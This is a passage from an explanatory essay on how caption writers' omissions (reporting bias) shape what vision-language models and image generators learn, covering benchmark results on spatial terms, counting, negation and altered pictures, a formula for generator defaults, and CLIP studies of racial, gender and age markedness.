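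A program that learns to predict captions that leave out a bicycle will learn to leave it out too. Misra and colleagues therefore trained one classifier for what a picture contains and another for what people would mention.

### Four predicted gaps

This method works for objects because annotators have drawn boxes around them, but nobody has listed every spatial relation in COCO, let alone everything absent from its photographs. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Amita Kamath and colleagues worked from theory instead, using Grice's maxims to predict four things that captions would leave out: where objects are in relation to one another, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or will happen next.

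Someone captioning a photo of a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog". Adding "left of" gives most readers more detail than they want, makes one animal seem more important, and leaves it unclear whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. When people do mention position, they tend to describe where the smaller, more movable thing is relative to the larger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster".

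"Six cats" takes more effort to write than "a group of cats" because the writer has to count, and few readers care about the exact number. A caption for a photograph of a cat and a dog won't mention that there are no parrots, and a caption for a photograph of a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will come down.

Caption writers also lack the guidance of a conversation, where speakers can usually tell what matters from a question someone has asked or implied. Someone who knew that the owner had just adopted the cat, for example, would say more about it. A caption writer who doesn't know the readers can rely only on general habits.

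A listener can assume a banana is yellow when the speaker doesn't mention its color, but she can't tell from "a cat and a dog" which animal is on the left. Position and number often have no default, so a model can find them only in the picture. To connect the picture with the word "left", it also needs captions that use the word.

### How often the words occur

Kamath and colleagues searched COCO's captions and the training text of three models whose data is public. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was trained mainly on LAION-2B, which pairs about two billion web images with the descriptions that web pages attach to them. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are vision-language models that write text, and each was trained on a mixture of collections.

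They looked for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position, the numbers from two to ten for counting, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time. Many hits, such as "jeans under $25", had nothing to do with the picture. So the researchers read 100 sampled hits for each skill in each collection, counted how many described something visible, and scaled down the raw figure to match. The table gives the percentage of texts before and after that correction.

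| Skill | LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3 → 0.1 | 3.7 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| Counting | 8.8 → 1.7 | 10.8 → 10.4 | 12.4 → 6.0 | 28.8 → 16.8 |
| Negation | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 5.2 → 1.4 | 6.0 → 3.2 |
| Time | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

The word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions, about thirty times the figure for all four spatial terms combined. Correcting for false hits made the most difference in LAION, where only about one in five numbers gave a count of something in the picture. In LLaVA-1.5's data, much of which GPT-4 wrote, many of the false hits were mistakes, such as "left of" for something on the right.

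These figures are shares of captions, not mention rates, because nobody counted how many photographs showed, for example, six of the same object. The researchers noticed that few of the photographs showed more than two of the same object, so captions lack numbers partly because of what people photograph. COCO's instructions also told caption writers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, so its figure for time is a poor guide to how often people mention time unprompted.

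The list of search terms is also short. It includes "not" but lacks "no" and "without", so the search would miss the negation in "a kitchen with no toaster". It lacks "behind" and "next to", and the researchers deliberately dropped "on" because web captions use it mostly in phrases like "on sale". The true totals must therefore be somewhat higher than those in the table. But even if the search missed nine spatial captions out of ten, spatial language would make up only about 1% of LAION.

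### What the models learned from them

A rate of 0.1% in two billion captions is still about two million captions, which doesn't sound hopelessly few for learning four spatial terms. Kamath and colleagues therefore tested the models directly, with four sets of pictures and a choice of answers for each:

- **Position:** 412 photographs of two household objects, one of them on, under, left of or right of the other.
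- **Counting:** 507 pictures with between two and ten of something, such as light bulbs.
- **Negation:** 800 pictures of an object, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". Three of the captions deny something that is true of the object, so only the fourth is correct.
- **Time:** 200 pictures from either before or after some event.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a selection of models.

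| | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 11 | 25 | 50 |
| OpenCLIP (five sizes) | 26–31 | 43–64 | 12–13 | 52–59 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 62 | 49 | 28 | 75 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 88 | 84 | 41 | 81 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 47 | 85 | 24 | 68 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98 | 86 | 56 | 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 92 | 42 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 91 | 22 | 95 |
| OpenAI o1 | 98 | 88 | 65 | 97 |
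| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenCLIP's accuracy on negation was about half the 25% that guessing would give. A model that recognised red chairs but ignored the word "not" would match a red chair with "a chair that is not red", and would be right only when it failed to see the colour. OpenCLIP came close to this pattern, with an accuracy on negated attributes of roughly 100% minus its accuracy at recognising the same attributes.

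OpenCLIP did best at counting, for which LAION has the most examples. However, the pictures used to test counting also came from LAION, so OpenCLIP may have seen them in training.

Contrastive models also struggle because of how they learn. If the other pictures in a training batch show cars and beaches, "cat" and "dog" are enough to match "a cat left of a dog" to its picture, and the model gains nothing by attending to "left". Kamath and colleagues point out that writers usually add such details only after naming the main things in the picture. A contrastive model can therefore ignore rare words even when the captions contain them, so the low scores don't reflect the effect of rarity alone.

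Across models, more training examples of a type of language generally went with better scores on it, but within Molmo the order is nearly reversed. Its training text has more negation (3.2%) than spatial language (2.2%) or language about time (0.3%), yet it scored only 41% on negation, compared with 88% on position and 81% on time. This is partly because Molmo also learned from the coordinates of objects, which help with position but don't show up in a search for words. Its handling of "before" and "after" may also come from the language model inside it.

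### More data, larger models, other languages

To test the effect of scale, the researchers gave the same questions to 32 versions of OpenCLIP, covering five model sizes and training sets of 80 million to two billion image-text pairs. Errors on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, fall steeply as models and data grow, but errors on position and time did not fall at all. Negation improved very slightly, with errors still at about 87%. Counting improved, but matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing, based on the fitted curve.

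They also tried a version of OpenCLIP whose training data included foreign captions translated into English. Earlier work had found that such captions improve object recognition, and speakers of other languages might mention what English speakers leave out. But this version scored lower than the same-sized model trained on LAION's English captions on position (27% versus 31%), time (52% versus 59%) and counting (23% versus 43%). It scored higher on negation (16% versus 12%), but still worse than guessing.

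Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit these things. The scores are weak evidence for that, because nobody counted the spatial words in the foreign captions. A shared habit of omission also would not by itself make a model's counting so much worse. The result shows that adding other languages does not easily solve the problem.

The paper's title is right about OpenCLIP. Adding more captions of the same kind doesn't change the proportion that mention position or time, and the curves for both are flat. But results from one family of contrastive models are weak evidence about models that learn in other ways. By 2024, several models scored above 90% on position. Qwen-VL scored 47% and its successor, Qwen2-VL, scored 98%. Both have about seven billion parameters, so the number of parameters can't explain the jump. The amount or kind of training data might, but the companies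 don't publish enough about their data to tell which.

So leaving information out of captions doesn't always prevent models from learning a skill. The strongest evidence that it limits them is negation, on which no model in the study scored above 65%. GPT-4o, which was excellent on the other three skills, did slightly worse than chance.

### The same skills in 2026

Vision-language models have nearly solved counting a few ordinary objects. In a 2026 comparison of six models, the Chinese developer Qwen lists scores from 90% to 98% on CountBench, the source of Kamath and colleagues' counting pictures.

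It is harder to judge how well models handle position, because high scores on household objects may not carry over to anything else. Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, replaced the objects with two sets of dots, one blue and one red. The red set was a shifted, stretched or rotated copy of the blue, and the model had to say, for example, which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Open models with seven or eight billion parameters scored 47–52%, close to chance, although such models score 85–94% on tests with recognisable scenes. One of them answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about rotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77–83%, and people scored 84–94%.

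The small models had the information they needed, since a simple classifier trained to read the direction from their internal numbers was right 80–86% of the time, even at the last layer before the answer. Further training on the dot questions raised the small models' overall accuracy to that of the large ones, but training with dots on a square grid did not help with questions about a circular one. Gazak and colleagues conclude that the models represent the arrangement but don't connect it to the words of the answer. This is roughly what one would expect from models trained on millions of pictures and few descriptions of position, though the study did not examine the training text.

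Questions that require a prediction are harder still. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) tests both what a scene shows and how it will change. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 58% and GPT-5.6 Luna 50%, each on its best question type. Guessing gives about 26%, and people did far better than either model.

Of these skills, contrastive models are still weakest at negation. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) gave OpenAI's original CLIP a choice of four captions. It chose correctly 69% of the time when the correct caption described what was in the picture, and 7% when that caption stated only what was not in it. In one search meant to exclude giraffes, the top four results all showed giraffes.

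The proposed remedy is a small program that finds the object a caption says is absent and treats CLIP's evidence for that object as evidence against the caption. This raised the accuracy of a LAION-trained version of CLIP from 25% to 82% without retraining the model. Evidently, CLIP could detect whether an object such as a toaster was present but could not make use of the word "no". However, the best results depend on comparing rival captions, which someone searching a photo library would not have.

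Models that write text do better with negation, but not well. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) asked models questions such as "Which animal is not standing?" Three open models of about eight billion parameters scored 65–73%. On a second set, which expressed negation without "not", "no" or "without", the same models scored 50–64% and GPT-4o scored 57%. Adding a sentence of advice on how to handle each type of question raised every model's score, in one case from 65% to 79%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models are small, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

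Understanding "no toaster" in a question is also easier than noticing unprompted that something is missing. For *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 pictures of hazards with captions that list only what is absent, such as the guard on an angle grinder or a nearby fire extinguisher. They report that current models struggle to write such captions.

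The task is limited to safety because most true statements about absence are useless, such as the statement that a building site has no basketball. An absence is worth reporting when people expect the thing to be there, so a model must represent what is normal before it can describe what is missing.

### Extra legs and extra stripes

A model's sense of what is normal can also cause it to misread a picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard, and asked five leading models of the time to count those features. The models made no mistakes on 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers were the usual number. They were right 2% of the time for animals with an extra leg.

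Several details suggest that recognising the subject triggers the error. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered it by two to six points. As with the dots, the models had the visual information, since a simple classifier could read the number of legs from the image-reading component with 95% accuracy. Telling the models to rely only on the image made little difference. In two open model families, larger models gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones.

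Some of the tasks were hard, though. The average includes optical illusions and the rows of a Go board, and people working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) dealt with this by keeping most of the numbers small and the parts easy to see, as in a rabbit with four ears. It tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, each pair containing one normal and one altered picture. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026) went beyond counting, with 300 pairs that also included blue bananas and mice hunting cats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the figures from the two 2026 studies are for multiple-choice questions.

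| Study | Who answered | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five models | 100 | 17 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 95 | 59 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 82 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 92 | 50 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 48 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 99 | 98 |

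In *CounterCount*, 77% of the models' wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual number. If the models were just bad at counting, their wrong answers would be more spread out. The human score is slightly inflated because it uses the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, but correcting for that would not close the 48-point gap between people and models.

The models could probably have scored higher, because the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by about four points. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts helped by about the same amount. Within most model families, larger models did better, the opposite of what Vo and colleagues had found in the models they tested.

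Models overlooked missing parts far more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when the editing had removed something, such as one of a dog's four legs, and 22% to 36% of the time when it had added something. This resembles the trouble with negation, because in both cases the model has to report that something is not there.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that the failure isn't inevitable. On Chen and colleagues' counting questions, it scored 79% on altered pictures and 80% on normal ones, while GPT-5.4 fell from 90% on normal pictures to 48% on altered ones. On yes-or-no questions, Gemini did slightly better on the altered pictures overall. But its scores on normal pictures were the lowest or among the lowest of the eight models, so it may be more likely to call any picture odd. Some of the questions are also confusing, such as one that asks what is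 unusual about a pair of hands even when the hands are normal.

None of these studies traces the errors to captions. Nearly all dogs have four legs, so a model that defaults to four is right about dogs in general, unlike the language models that overestimated how common murder is. Its mistake is to answer four even when the picture shows a different number. Reporting bias could contribute, because people don't write "a dog with four legs" under a photograph, so captions give a model little training in matching numbers to the legs in a picture. But a model could learn the same default from photographs alone, or from a zoology textbook.

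The expectation is also useful when a picture is blurred or something hides a leg. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026), a follow-up that uses Chen and colleagues' pictures, warns that weakening a model's expectations uniformly can correct its answers about altered pictures but cause new mistakes on normal ones.

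## Why can one omission push different models in opposite directions?

The language models of 2020 overestimated how common murder is, as expected if people mainly write about unusual things. Image generators tend to err the other way. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the generator Qwen-Image scene descriptions that evoke a stereotype without specifying it. The stereotype appeared in 52% of the pictures and its opposite in 5%. *DIMCIM* (2025) reports the same pattern for objects. Generators asked for an airplane, a table or a bird tended to draw a passenger airplane, a wooden table or a perched bird, though some could draw a military airplane, a glass table or a flying bird on request.

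An image generator introduces a distortion when it draws the usual thing more often than its training pictures show it. Drawing the usual thing most of the time is not a distortion in itself, since most birds in photographs may well be perched. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that women were 25% of the engineers in a sample of training pictures but only 10% of the engineers drawn by Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

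The same captions can cause both errors. A model trained only on captions learns about a feature from the captions that mention it, while an image generator given a prompt that doesn't mention the feature relies on images whose captions also leave it out.

### A thousand photographs

In an invented example, a collection has 1,000 photographs of people, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The caption writers name the group for 5% of the A photographs and 50% of the B photographs. They caption the rest "a photo of a person".

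| | Group A | Group B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Captions that name the group | 30 | 200 | 13% |
| Bare captions | 570 | 200 | 74% |

The text mentions a group 230 times, and 87% of those mentions are of B. A language model trained only on the text will represent B as much larger than A if it treats the mentions as a fair sample. An image generator asked for "a photo of a person" draws on the 770 pictures with that caption, so 74% of the people it generates will be from A.

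By contrast, a model that labels pictures learns when people mention the group. It will caption 95% of the A photographs but only 50% of the B photographs as simply "a person". Misra and colleagues designed their pair of classifiers to avoid this problem.

CLIP is a less straightforward case, because its training rewards captions that fit one picture and not the others, which works against a general caption like "a photo of a person". Even so, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that CLIP often scored the general caption higher for white faces, while for Black and Asian faces it scored captions that named the race higher.

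### The general formula

Let *p* be the share of A in the photographs, and let *m*A and *m*B be the mention rates for the two groups. The share of A among the bare captions is then

*p*(1 − *m*A) / [*p*(1 − *m*A) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*B)].

This is greater than *p* exactly when *m*A is less than *m*B. The reason is easier to see using odds, the number of A photographs for each B photograph. In the example, the odds are 1.5. For the generator, the captions multiply the odds by (1 − *m*A)/(1 − *m*B), which is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. For the reader of text, they multiply the odds by *m*A/*m*B, which is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. Whenever people name B more often than A, the generator's multiplier is above 1 and the reader's is below 1, so the two models err in opposite directions.

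Equal mention rates remove both errors, even if the rates are low. If writers named the group in 5% of photographs, captions would mention A 30 times and B 20 times, leaving 570 bare captions for A and 380 for B. A's share is 60% among both the mentions and the bare captions. A model might still struggle to learn what the names mean if captions hardly ever used them, as happened with "left of", but it would not get the proportions wrong.

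The two errors can also differ greatly in size. Suppose writers name the group in only 0.5% of A photographs and 5% of B photographs. Mentions of B are still ten times as likely, so B still makes up 87% of the mentions in the reader's text. But nearly all the captions are now bare, and the generator draws 61% A, almost the true figure. A large imbalance in what people write about can therefore mislead a language model badly while barely affecting an image generator. The generator is far off only when writers name one group in a large share of its photographs.

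The formula also separates reporting bias from selection bias. Adding photographs of B, captioned the same way, would make the generator draw B more often. It would not change how often a captioning model names the group, because that depends only on the mention rates.

People's descriptions have this kind of imbalance. According to *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), the English captions of Flickr30K, a collection of photographs, use words like "asian" and "black" much more often than "white" or "caucasian". That difference could partly reflect who is in the photographs, but Dutch and German describers rarely mentioned that someone was white except to distinguish them from someone else in the picture. The group that goes unnamed depends on who writes the captions. The paper also cites a finding that Japanese workers captioning COCO's photographs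 often used words for "foreign" and "overseas". By the formula, a generator trained on their captions would draw fewer of the people they called foreign than one trained on the same photographs with the original captions.

### How far captions alone can push a generator

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) used prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic" to generate 3,200 pictures with two commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. More than 96% of the pictures showed people classified as white.

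Going from 60% to 96% means multiplying the odds by 16, from 1.5 to 24. If captions name A in 5% of its photographs, they must name B in about 94% of its photographs to produce that increase. That is more than one could reasonably expect. Speakers in Westerbeek and colleagues' study named the colour of only 75% of atypically coloured objects, even though things like fruit in the wrong colour are much odder than a person from a minority group.

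Captions need to name B much less often if more of the photographs show A. If 80% show A, captions would have to name B 84% of the time, and if 90% do, only 64% of the time. So a default as strong as the one Balestri measured probably needs uneven mention rates plus either lopsided photographs or some cause other than captions.

### Testing the assumptions on engineers

The formula assumes that a generator reproduces the proportions in the training pictures whose captions match the prompt, and that bare captions differ from the others only in omitting the feature in question. Seshadri and colleagues could test both assumptions because Stable Diffusion's training data, LAION, is public. They took pictures whose captions named one of 62 occupations, used CLIP to classify each person as male or female, and compared the results with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts such as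 "A photo of the face of an engineer".

In LAION, women were 40% of the engineers whose captions gave their gender and 10% of those whose captions did not. Women were 25% of engineers overall, so half the captions must have given the gender. Of every 100 engineers, captions therefore gave the gender of 20 of the 25 women (80%) and 30 of the 75 men (40%).

Putting those rates into the formula has to give 10% women among the bare captions, because the rates were calculated from that 10%. The share of women in the generated pictures was also 10%, and this is a real test because that share wasn't used in the calculation.

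Captions for other occupations show a similar pattern. They gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. They also used female words less often for occupations where more of the pictures showed women (a correlation of −0.46), which fits the contrast between "nurse" and "male nurse".

But the engineers are an unusually clear case. Across all the occupations and four prompts, the generated pictures were on average 12.6 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures. When Seshadri and colleagues compared them only with training pictures whose captions did not give the gender, the gap fell to 8.7 points. By this measure, leaving gender out of the prompt accounts for about a third of the amplification.

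Much of the rest arises because captions and prompts differ in other ways, contrary to the formula's second assumption. A caption may leave out "man" but mention a beard. In LAION, "president" often means the head of a company or a basketball team, but Stable Diffusion tended to draw a national leader when given only the word. Small changes of wording also matter. For example, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Choosing bare captions that closely resembled the prompts cut the gap to 4.4 points.

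The assumption that generators reproduce their training proportions was more accurate. When the training captions themselves were used as prompts, the generated proportions differed from the training proportions by 0.7 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points for captions that did not give the gender. When the caption did give it, the generated person's gender matched the training picture 98% of the time.

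Dai and colleagues' results show that this doesn't always hold. Where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, but requests for its opposite succeeded only 54% of the time. A generator that simply reproduced pictures whose captions matched the prompt should manage both. These were the hardest cases in a test built from stereotypes, and drawing a whole scene is harder than drawing a woman instead of a man. Still, uneven mention rates can't explain why a generator fails to draw what the prompt asks for.

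### Back to the banana

Suppose that 80 of 100 bananas are yellow and 20 are green, and that people name the colour at the rates from Westerbeek and colleagues' second experiment, 14.3% for typical colours and 75.3% for atypical ones. They would mention about 11 yellow bananas and 15 green ones, so a reader would think green was more common. About 74 descriptions would omit the colour, and 69 of those would be of yellow bananas. A generator asked for "a banana" would therefore draw a yellow one 93% of the time.

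Text can mislead a reader about an object's usual colour. Paik and colleagues found that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in books. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) found that green was also the colour most often written before "banana" in LAION's captions, and that black was the colour most often written before "swan".

The laboratory rates predict the direction of this error but not its size. If one banana in five is green, the ratio in books implies that writers mention the colour of a green banana about 17 times as often as that of a yellow one. In the experiment, people named atypical colours about five times as often as typical ones. The difference is larger if green bananas are not very atypical, and *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) describes bananas as "typically yellow or green".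 People may also have reasons to write about green bananas that don't arise when they are picking one out of a grid.

For generators, there is some evidence that pictures supply what captions leave out. Picking the colour word that most often came before each noun in LAION gave the right colour for 55% of the objects on one list and 71% on another. *Is BERT Blind?* reports that CLIP and two similar models, all trained on captioned images, did better on both lists. These results don't test the 93% figure, which would require counting the yellow bananas in both the training pictures and the generated ones.

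If people always name a feature, the formula predicts that a bare prompt will never produce it. In the experiment with yellow, brown and blue bananas in *When redundancy is useful*, speakers always named the colour of a blue banana when they needed it to tell two bananas apart. A generator trained on captions like that would never draw a blue banana unless someone asked for one, however many blue bananas its training pictures contained.

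The reader's error shrinks when people are asked specifically to label features. Zhang and colleagues collected colours from Visual Genome, a set of photographs in which people have labelled objects' attributes. For objects with one typical colour, the most frequent label matched people's judgments 80% of the time, compared with 35% for colours taken from sentences in Wikipedia. The most frequent colour for penguins in Wikipedia was blue, because one species is called the blue penguin.

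### When the prompt contains a marked feature

A talk abstract for a philosophy conference, AAP (2026), proposes that generative systems over-represent dominant, unmarked groups when a prompt lacks socially marked features, and over-represent marked groups when it has them. A marked feature is anything that people in a given society find noteworthy, such as a setting they associate with a minority.

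*Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (Ferreira, 2025) develops the same idea and reports a small pilot study. ChatGPT-4o wrote 20 short stories about each of four occupations and had the image generator DALL-E 3 illustrate them. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were white men, as were most of the poets. The only poet who was not white appeared in a story set at a "cultural festival".

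That poet is a vivid example, but only one picture. Ferreira, who classified all 80 pictures alone, suggests that the detailed stories bypassed OpenAI's measures for making pictures of people more diverse. The explanation is also hard to test without a list of marked settings drawn up in advance. For example, Ferreira suggested only after the pictures were made that there were no Black pastors because none of the stories had a setting that people associate with them.

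The formula matches the first half of the prediction but complicates the second. Suppose 100 photographs of cultural festivals show 20 people from A and 80 from B, and captions name the groups at the same rates as before, 5% and 50%. The bare captions then cover 19 people from A and 40 from B. A generator asked for "a person at a cultural festival" will draw B about two-thirds of the time. The majority does switch, but because most of the people photographed are from B, and the generator still draws B less often than its 80% share of the photographs.

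Whether this counts as over-representing B depends on the comparison. There may be too many members of B compared with real festivals, if photographers favour certain kinds, but there are too few compared with the training pictures. Captions could push the generator's share of B above that of the training pictures only if writers named A more often than B in that setting. This is possible because writers may expect people at such a festival to belong to B, just as people expect a nurse to be a woman. Ferreira did not compare the generated pictures with training data, so the pilot can't distinguish these explanations.

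Prompt revision is another complication. ChatGPT-4o turned each story into a new description before DALL-E 3 drew it, and many commercial systems revise prompts similarly. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) gave three such systems 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", with and without a named country. They measured how much naming the country changed the meaning of the revised prompt.

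The systems changed prompts least when the prompts named the United States. For non-Western and non-English-speaking countries, they made larger changes and added the same few stereotypical terms to prompts on unrelated subjects. Translation may explain part of the difference in meaning, since the researchers wrote the prompts for most countries in a local language.

Another test avoided that problem by using only English prompts, for the United States, Britain, Australia and India. Urman and colleagues gave the original and revised prompts to two image generators that do not rewrite prompts, and concluded from the pictures that the revision itself caused stereotyping. This supports the second half of the prediction, that a marked feature leads to special treatment, but here the language model added the stereotype before the image generator received the prompt.

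## Whom and what do image systems treat as the default?

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP gives higher scores to captions that mention race, gender or age for some people but not for others. They used 86,744 photographs from FairFace, a set of faces that online workers labeled by apparent race, gender and age. For each photograph, they compared CLIP's score for "a photo of a person" with its scores for seven captions that added a race or ethnicity, such as "a photo of a Black person". If the bare caption scored higher than all seven, they counted the person as unmarked for race. They repeated the test for gender with two captions and for age with nine, each giving an age range.

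| Rival captions | People in the photographs | Bare caption scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Seven races or ethnicities | White | 47.9% |
| | Middle Eastern | about 17% |
| | Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian | 5.0% or less |
| Two genders | Men | 26.7% |
| | Women | 15.2% |
| Nine age ranges | Aged 30–39 | 58–59% |
| | Over 70 | 6.7% |
| | Under 10 | less than 1% |

The percentages can't be compared between the three contests, because the number and wording of the rival captions differ.

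The results for gender varied with age. The caption that named no gender scored higher than both captions that did for 39% of women over 70, but for only 8.5% of women in their thirties. The gap is too large to be explained by older women being harder to recognise as women. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that CLIP's scores follow the categories people use in captions more than the visible details of the picture.

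Captions that named a gender also began to outscore the bare caption at a younger age for girls than for boys. Among children aged three to nine, the bare caption scored higher for 59% of boys and 38% of girls. Among adults, captions that named an age began to outscore the bare caption earlier for women than for men. Among people in their fifties, the bare caption scored higher than the age captions for 47% of men and 25% of women.

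### A firm result on race and a shaky one on gender

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* repeated the test with three sets of faces: adults from the photograph collections FairFace and UTKFace, and 18,000 computer-generated faces. The study reports a "markedness" percentage, which is the share of faces for which the bare caption scored higher than a caption naming the group. Despite the name, a higher percentage means the group is less marked.

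| | Computer-generated | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51% | 54% | 33% |
| Black | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Asian | less than 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Men | 3% | 0% | 21% |
| Women | 7% | 0% | 12% |

The result for race held in all three sets. The computer-generated faces are the best evidence, because the program that made them could change a face's apparent race while keeping its pose, lighting and expression the same. With ordinary photographs, CLIP might have been responding to some other difference between pictures of White people and pictures of other people.

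The result for gender did not replicate. Men were unmarked more often than women in only one set, and in the computer-generated set women were unmarked more often. In FairFace, the bare caption never scored highest, although Wolfe and Caliskan had found that it did for more than a quarter of the men in the same collection. The replication left out everyone under 20, which would lower the figure but not to zero. The rest of the difference may come from the wording of the captions, since Wolfe and Caliskan used "a photo of a male person", which few people would write under a picture of a man.

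The replication also recorded how high "a photo of a person" scored without a rival caption. Among the computer-generated faces, it scored highest for Asian women and lowest for Black men, so White faces were not the best match for the word "person". The contest between captions shows only that adding "White" to the caption often fails to raise the score for a White face, while adding the race nearly always raises it for a Black or Asian face.

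### Faces halfway between two groups

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, examined how CLIP matches the word "White" to faces. Hypodescent is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the group with lower status, as in the American "one-drop rule". The researchers started with photographs of people who had stated their own race. They used an image generator to turn a Black, Asian or Latino face into a White one of the same sex in steps of 5%, which gave a series of 21 faces. They made 1,000 series for each of the six combinations of race and sex, then checked which of two captions CLIP scored higher for the middle face.

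| Middle face | Share scoring higher for the minority caption than for the White one |
|---|---|
| Asian and White women | 89% |
| Latina and White women | 76% |
| Black and White women | 70% |
| Black and White men | 54% |
| Asian and White men | 47% |
| Latino and White men | 45% |

The pattern was strong for women, slight for Black and White men, and absent for the other men. Psychologists have also found hypodescent in people's judgments, but in those it is stronger for men, so CLIP's pattern is not simply a copy of human behaviour.

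The scores behind these percentages are more informative. In the series for Black and White men, the Black caption's average score fell steadily as the faces became whiter. The White caption's score hardly moved and stayed almost level with the score for "a photo of a person". The same was broadly true of the other series. Across each set of 21,000 faces, scores for "person" correlated at 0.60 to 0.82 with scores for "White", but at only 0.11 to 0.40 with scores for the other group.

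The halfway test therefore compares a score that moves with one that barely does. The point where they cross depends partly on how high each caption generally scores, so it may not fall at the middle face. That makes the percentages in the table a weak measure of how CLIP treats mixed ancestry. But the flat line is good evidence that "White" adds almost nothing to "person". It may also explain why the bare caption scored higher for only about half of the White people in FairFace, since which caption comes out ahead is close to random when the two score nearly the same.

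The caption "a photo of a mixed race person" worked in a similar way. For faces near the middle of the Black and White men's series, it scored higher than either single-race caption. Its score should have peaked there, but it was higher towards the Black end than towards the White end. CLIP seems to have learned "mixed race" partly as a term for people who aren't White.

A model can mark a group without associating it with unpleasant words. CLIP named both the Black and Asian groups almost every time, but their associations differed. Faces that scored higher for the Black caption tended to be closer to unpleasant words such as "grief" and "disaster" (a correlation with unpleasantness of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women), while faces that scored higher for the Asian caption tended to be closer to pleasant words (−0.43 for men and −0.22 for women).

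### How alike CLIP makes the members of a group

Wolfe and Caliskan used a second measure, self-similarity, which needs no captions. It compares the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for different photographs. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. A group's self-similarity is the average over every pair of its *n* photographs:

*s* = (sum of cos(*i*, *j*) over all *i* ≠ *j*) / (*n*² − *n*).

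If CLIP responds strongly to old age, for example, it should place photographs of old people close together, giving them high self-similarity. Photographs of White people had the lowest self-similarity of the seven racial groups, at 0.573, compared with 0.604 for Black people and 0.626 for Indian people. Men scored 0.566 and women 0.592. The gap between the sexes widened with age, from 0.036 among people in their forties to 0.071 among those over 70. When the researchers divided people by race, gender and age together, the ten least self-similar groups were all male, and six of them were White.

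Self-similarity is weaker evidence than the caption comparison. Most of the differences are small, and some groups may look more alike than others. Children under three had the highest score of any age group, 0.692, but this may be because babies resemble one another. The two measures also give conflicting results for some groups. Black men in their twenties were among the least self-similar groups, although for Black people CLIP almost always scored a caption that named the race higher than one that didn't.

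### What the generators draw

If caption writers seldom mention that someone is White, then by the formula linking mention rates to defaults, a generator given a prompt that doesn't mention race should draw White people more often than they appear in its training pictures. Early systems did lean that way, whatever the cause. OpenAI used a larger version of CLIP to train its 2022 generator, DALL-E 2. Wolfe and colleagues quote DALL-E 2's documentation as saying that the system tended to "overrepresent people who are White-passing".

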